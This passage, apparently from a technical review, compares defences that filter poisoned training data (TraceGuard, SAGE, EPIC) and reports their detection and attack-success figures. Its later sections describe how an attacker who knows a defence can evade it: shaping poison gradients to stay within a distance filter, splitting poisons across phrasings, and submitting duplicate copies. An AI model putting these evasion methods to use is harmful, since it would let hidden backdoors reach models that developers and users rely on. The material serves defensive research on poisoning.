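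TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for image-text data, also uses only features, though the argument for it involves gradients. The gradients from a small set of poisons must push the model in a common direction, so the poisons are likely to have something in common. The victim can't compute these gradients before training, so TraceGuard looks for shared patterns in features from two fixed public encoders, one for images and one for text.

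For each image-text pair, the filter checks whether images similar to the pair's image also have similar texts, and whether texts similar to its text also have similar images. It also measures how common the pair's phrases are in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit the image's neighbours better. It ranks the whole dataset by several combinations of these measures and finds pairs near the top of more than one ranking. If many of these pairs share a phrase that is otherwise rare, the filter removes every pair containing that phrase. The number of pairs removed depends on how clearly the suspicious group stands out, so the victim doesn't need to know what fraction of the data is poisoned.

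Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. After training on the filtered data, 13 of them succeeded at most 1% of the time. But in one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons and the success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the poisons TraceGuard had detected left a 79% success rate, while removing all of them left 1.6%.

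TraceGuard removed every poison of another attack in the main comparison, but when the researchers varied the number of poisons, it missed them at all four poison shares below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset drawn from several sources.

*SAGE* also uses features, but compares each image's features with those of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The defender first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a different set of images, so that pictures of the same kind have similar features. Each unverified image then gets a poison score, which is the average of the verified labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), weighted heavily towards the most similar examples. The defender removes images that score 0.5 or more.

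In its CIFAR-10 tests of single-target attacks, *SAGE* used 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisons. In each test it found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average, removed at most 2% of the data, and left no more than 5% of the attacks successful. It did less well against four backdoor attacks, leaving success rates between 13% and 46%, compared with about 90% or more without a defence.

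Getting even two verified poisons may take a lot of work. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert checking images at random needs to inspect about 200 on average to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, finding two would take more than 1,400 inspections. An investigation into a known attack might produce verified poisons with less work. The experiments assume that the verified clean images contain no mistakes.

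The accuracy figures in *SAGE*'s gradient-matching tests are hard to interpret. Accuracy was about 95% without a defence and between 88% and 91% with the five defences, including one that removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five points, so the defended runs may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which could also have affected the success rates.

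### Hiding a poison without weakening it

An attacker who knows the defence can try to make poison gradients resemble clean ones. Defenders usually reply that a poison works only because its gradient differs from a clean one, so reducing the difference also weakens the poison.

For a single step, the reply has a simple proof. Suppose the victim removes every sample whose gradient is further than r from the average clean gradient. The full gradient is

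(1 − λ) · g_clean + λ · g_poison = g_clean + λ · (g_poison − g_clean)

The last term now has length at most λr, so the poisons can change the step by at most ηλr. If r is zero, they have no effect beyond that of clean samples.

But the filter's cutoff distance r can't be small, because clean gradients also differ from one another. Suppose they vary independently by about s in each of d directions. A typical clean gradient is then about s√d from the average, but differs from it by only about s in the direction the attacker wants. A poisoned sample's gradient can differ by the full s√d in that direction and still be no further from the average than a typical clean gradient. This gives the attacker an advantage of √d, which is about 3,300 for ResNet-18. The advantage is usually smaller in practice because real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, and the attacker also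 has to find an image that produces the gradient. Even so, a filter that measures only distance can miss a strong poison. The Little is Enough attack exploits the same weakness in servers that filter workers' gradients.

Li and colleagues argue more generally that if an attack succeeds, and approximation errors and interactions between samples are too small to explain its success, then the poisons sharing some pattern must have an average gradient that moves the model towards the attacker's goal. Their gradients therefore can't all cancel out, but they may still resemble clean ones, and the pattern may not be visible in a public encoder's features, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

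TraceGuard had mixed results in tests against attackers who knew how it worked. One attacker altered both the images and the wording of the poisons, and TraceGuard then found only 1% of them. But even with no defence in place, these changes cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. Another attacker divided the poisons between two alternative phrasings. TraceGuard's detection rate fell to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The original attack had reached about 31% with no filter, so this attacker kept roughly half of the original effect.

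De Gaspari and colleagues found that the poisons whose features overlapped with those of clean images were mostly ones that failed to change the model's behaviour. This fits the reply, but the attacks weren't designed to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show that making a poison look clean weakens it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' regression attacks are better evidence, because the researchers designed those poisons to avoid detection, and each did less damage as a result.

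EPIC has had no comparable test. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence, but they tested it on poisons made without taking it into account. To get past EPIC, effective poisons would need to form groups with similar gradients, which they think would be hard to arrange and might weaken the attack. An attacker who can add samples may find it easier to submit each effective poison twice. The two copies have the same gradient, so if one is chosen as a medoid, its group has at least one other member and EPIC keeps both copies. Removing exact duplicates first would stop this, but the attacker could then try slightly different copies.

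*SAGE* relies on poisons resembling one another. It suggests that an attacker could counter it by making the poisons more varied, though this could make each one less effective. Nobody has measured that trade-off for *SAGE*. More varied poisons might also be easier for EPIC to find, since it removes samples that resemble no others. But the two methods measure similarity differently, so an attacker might be able to vary the poisons' features while keeping their gradients similar.
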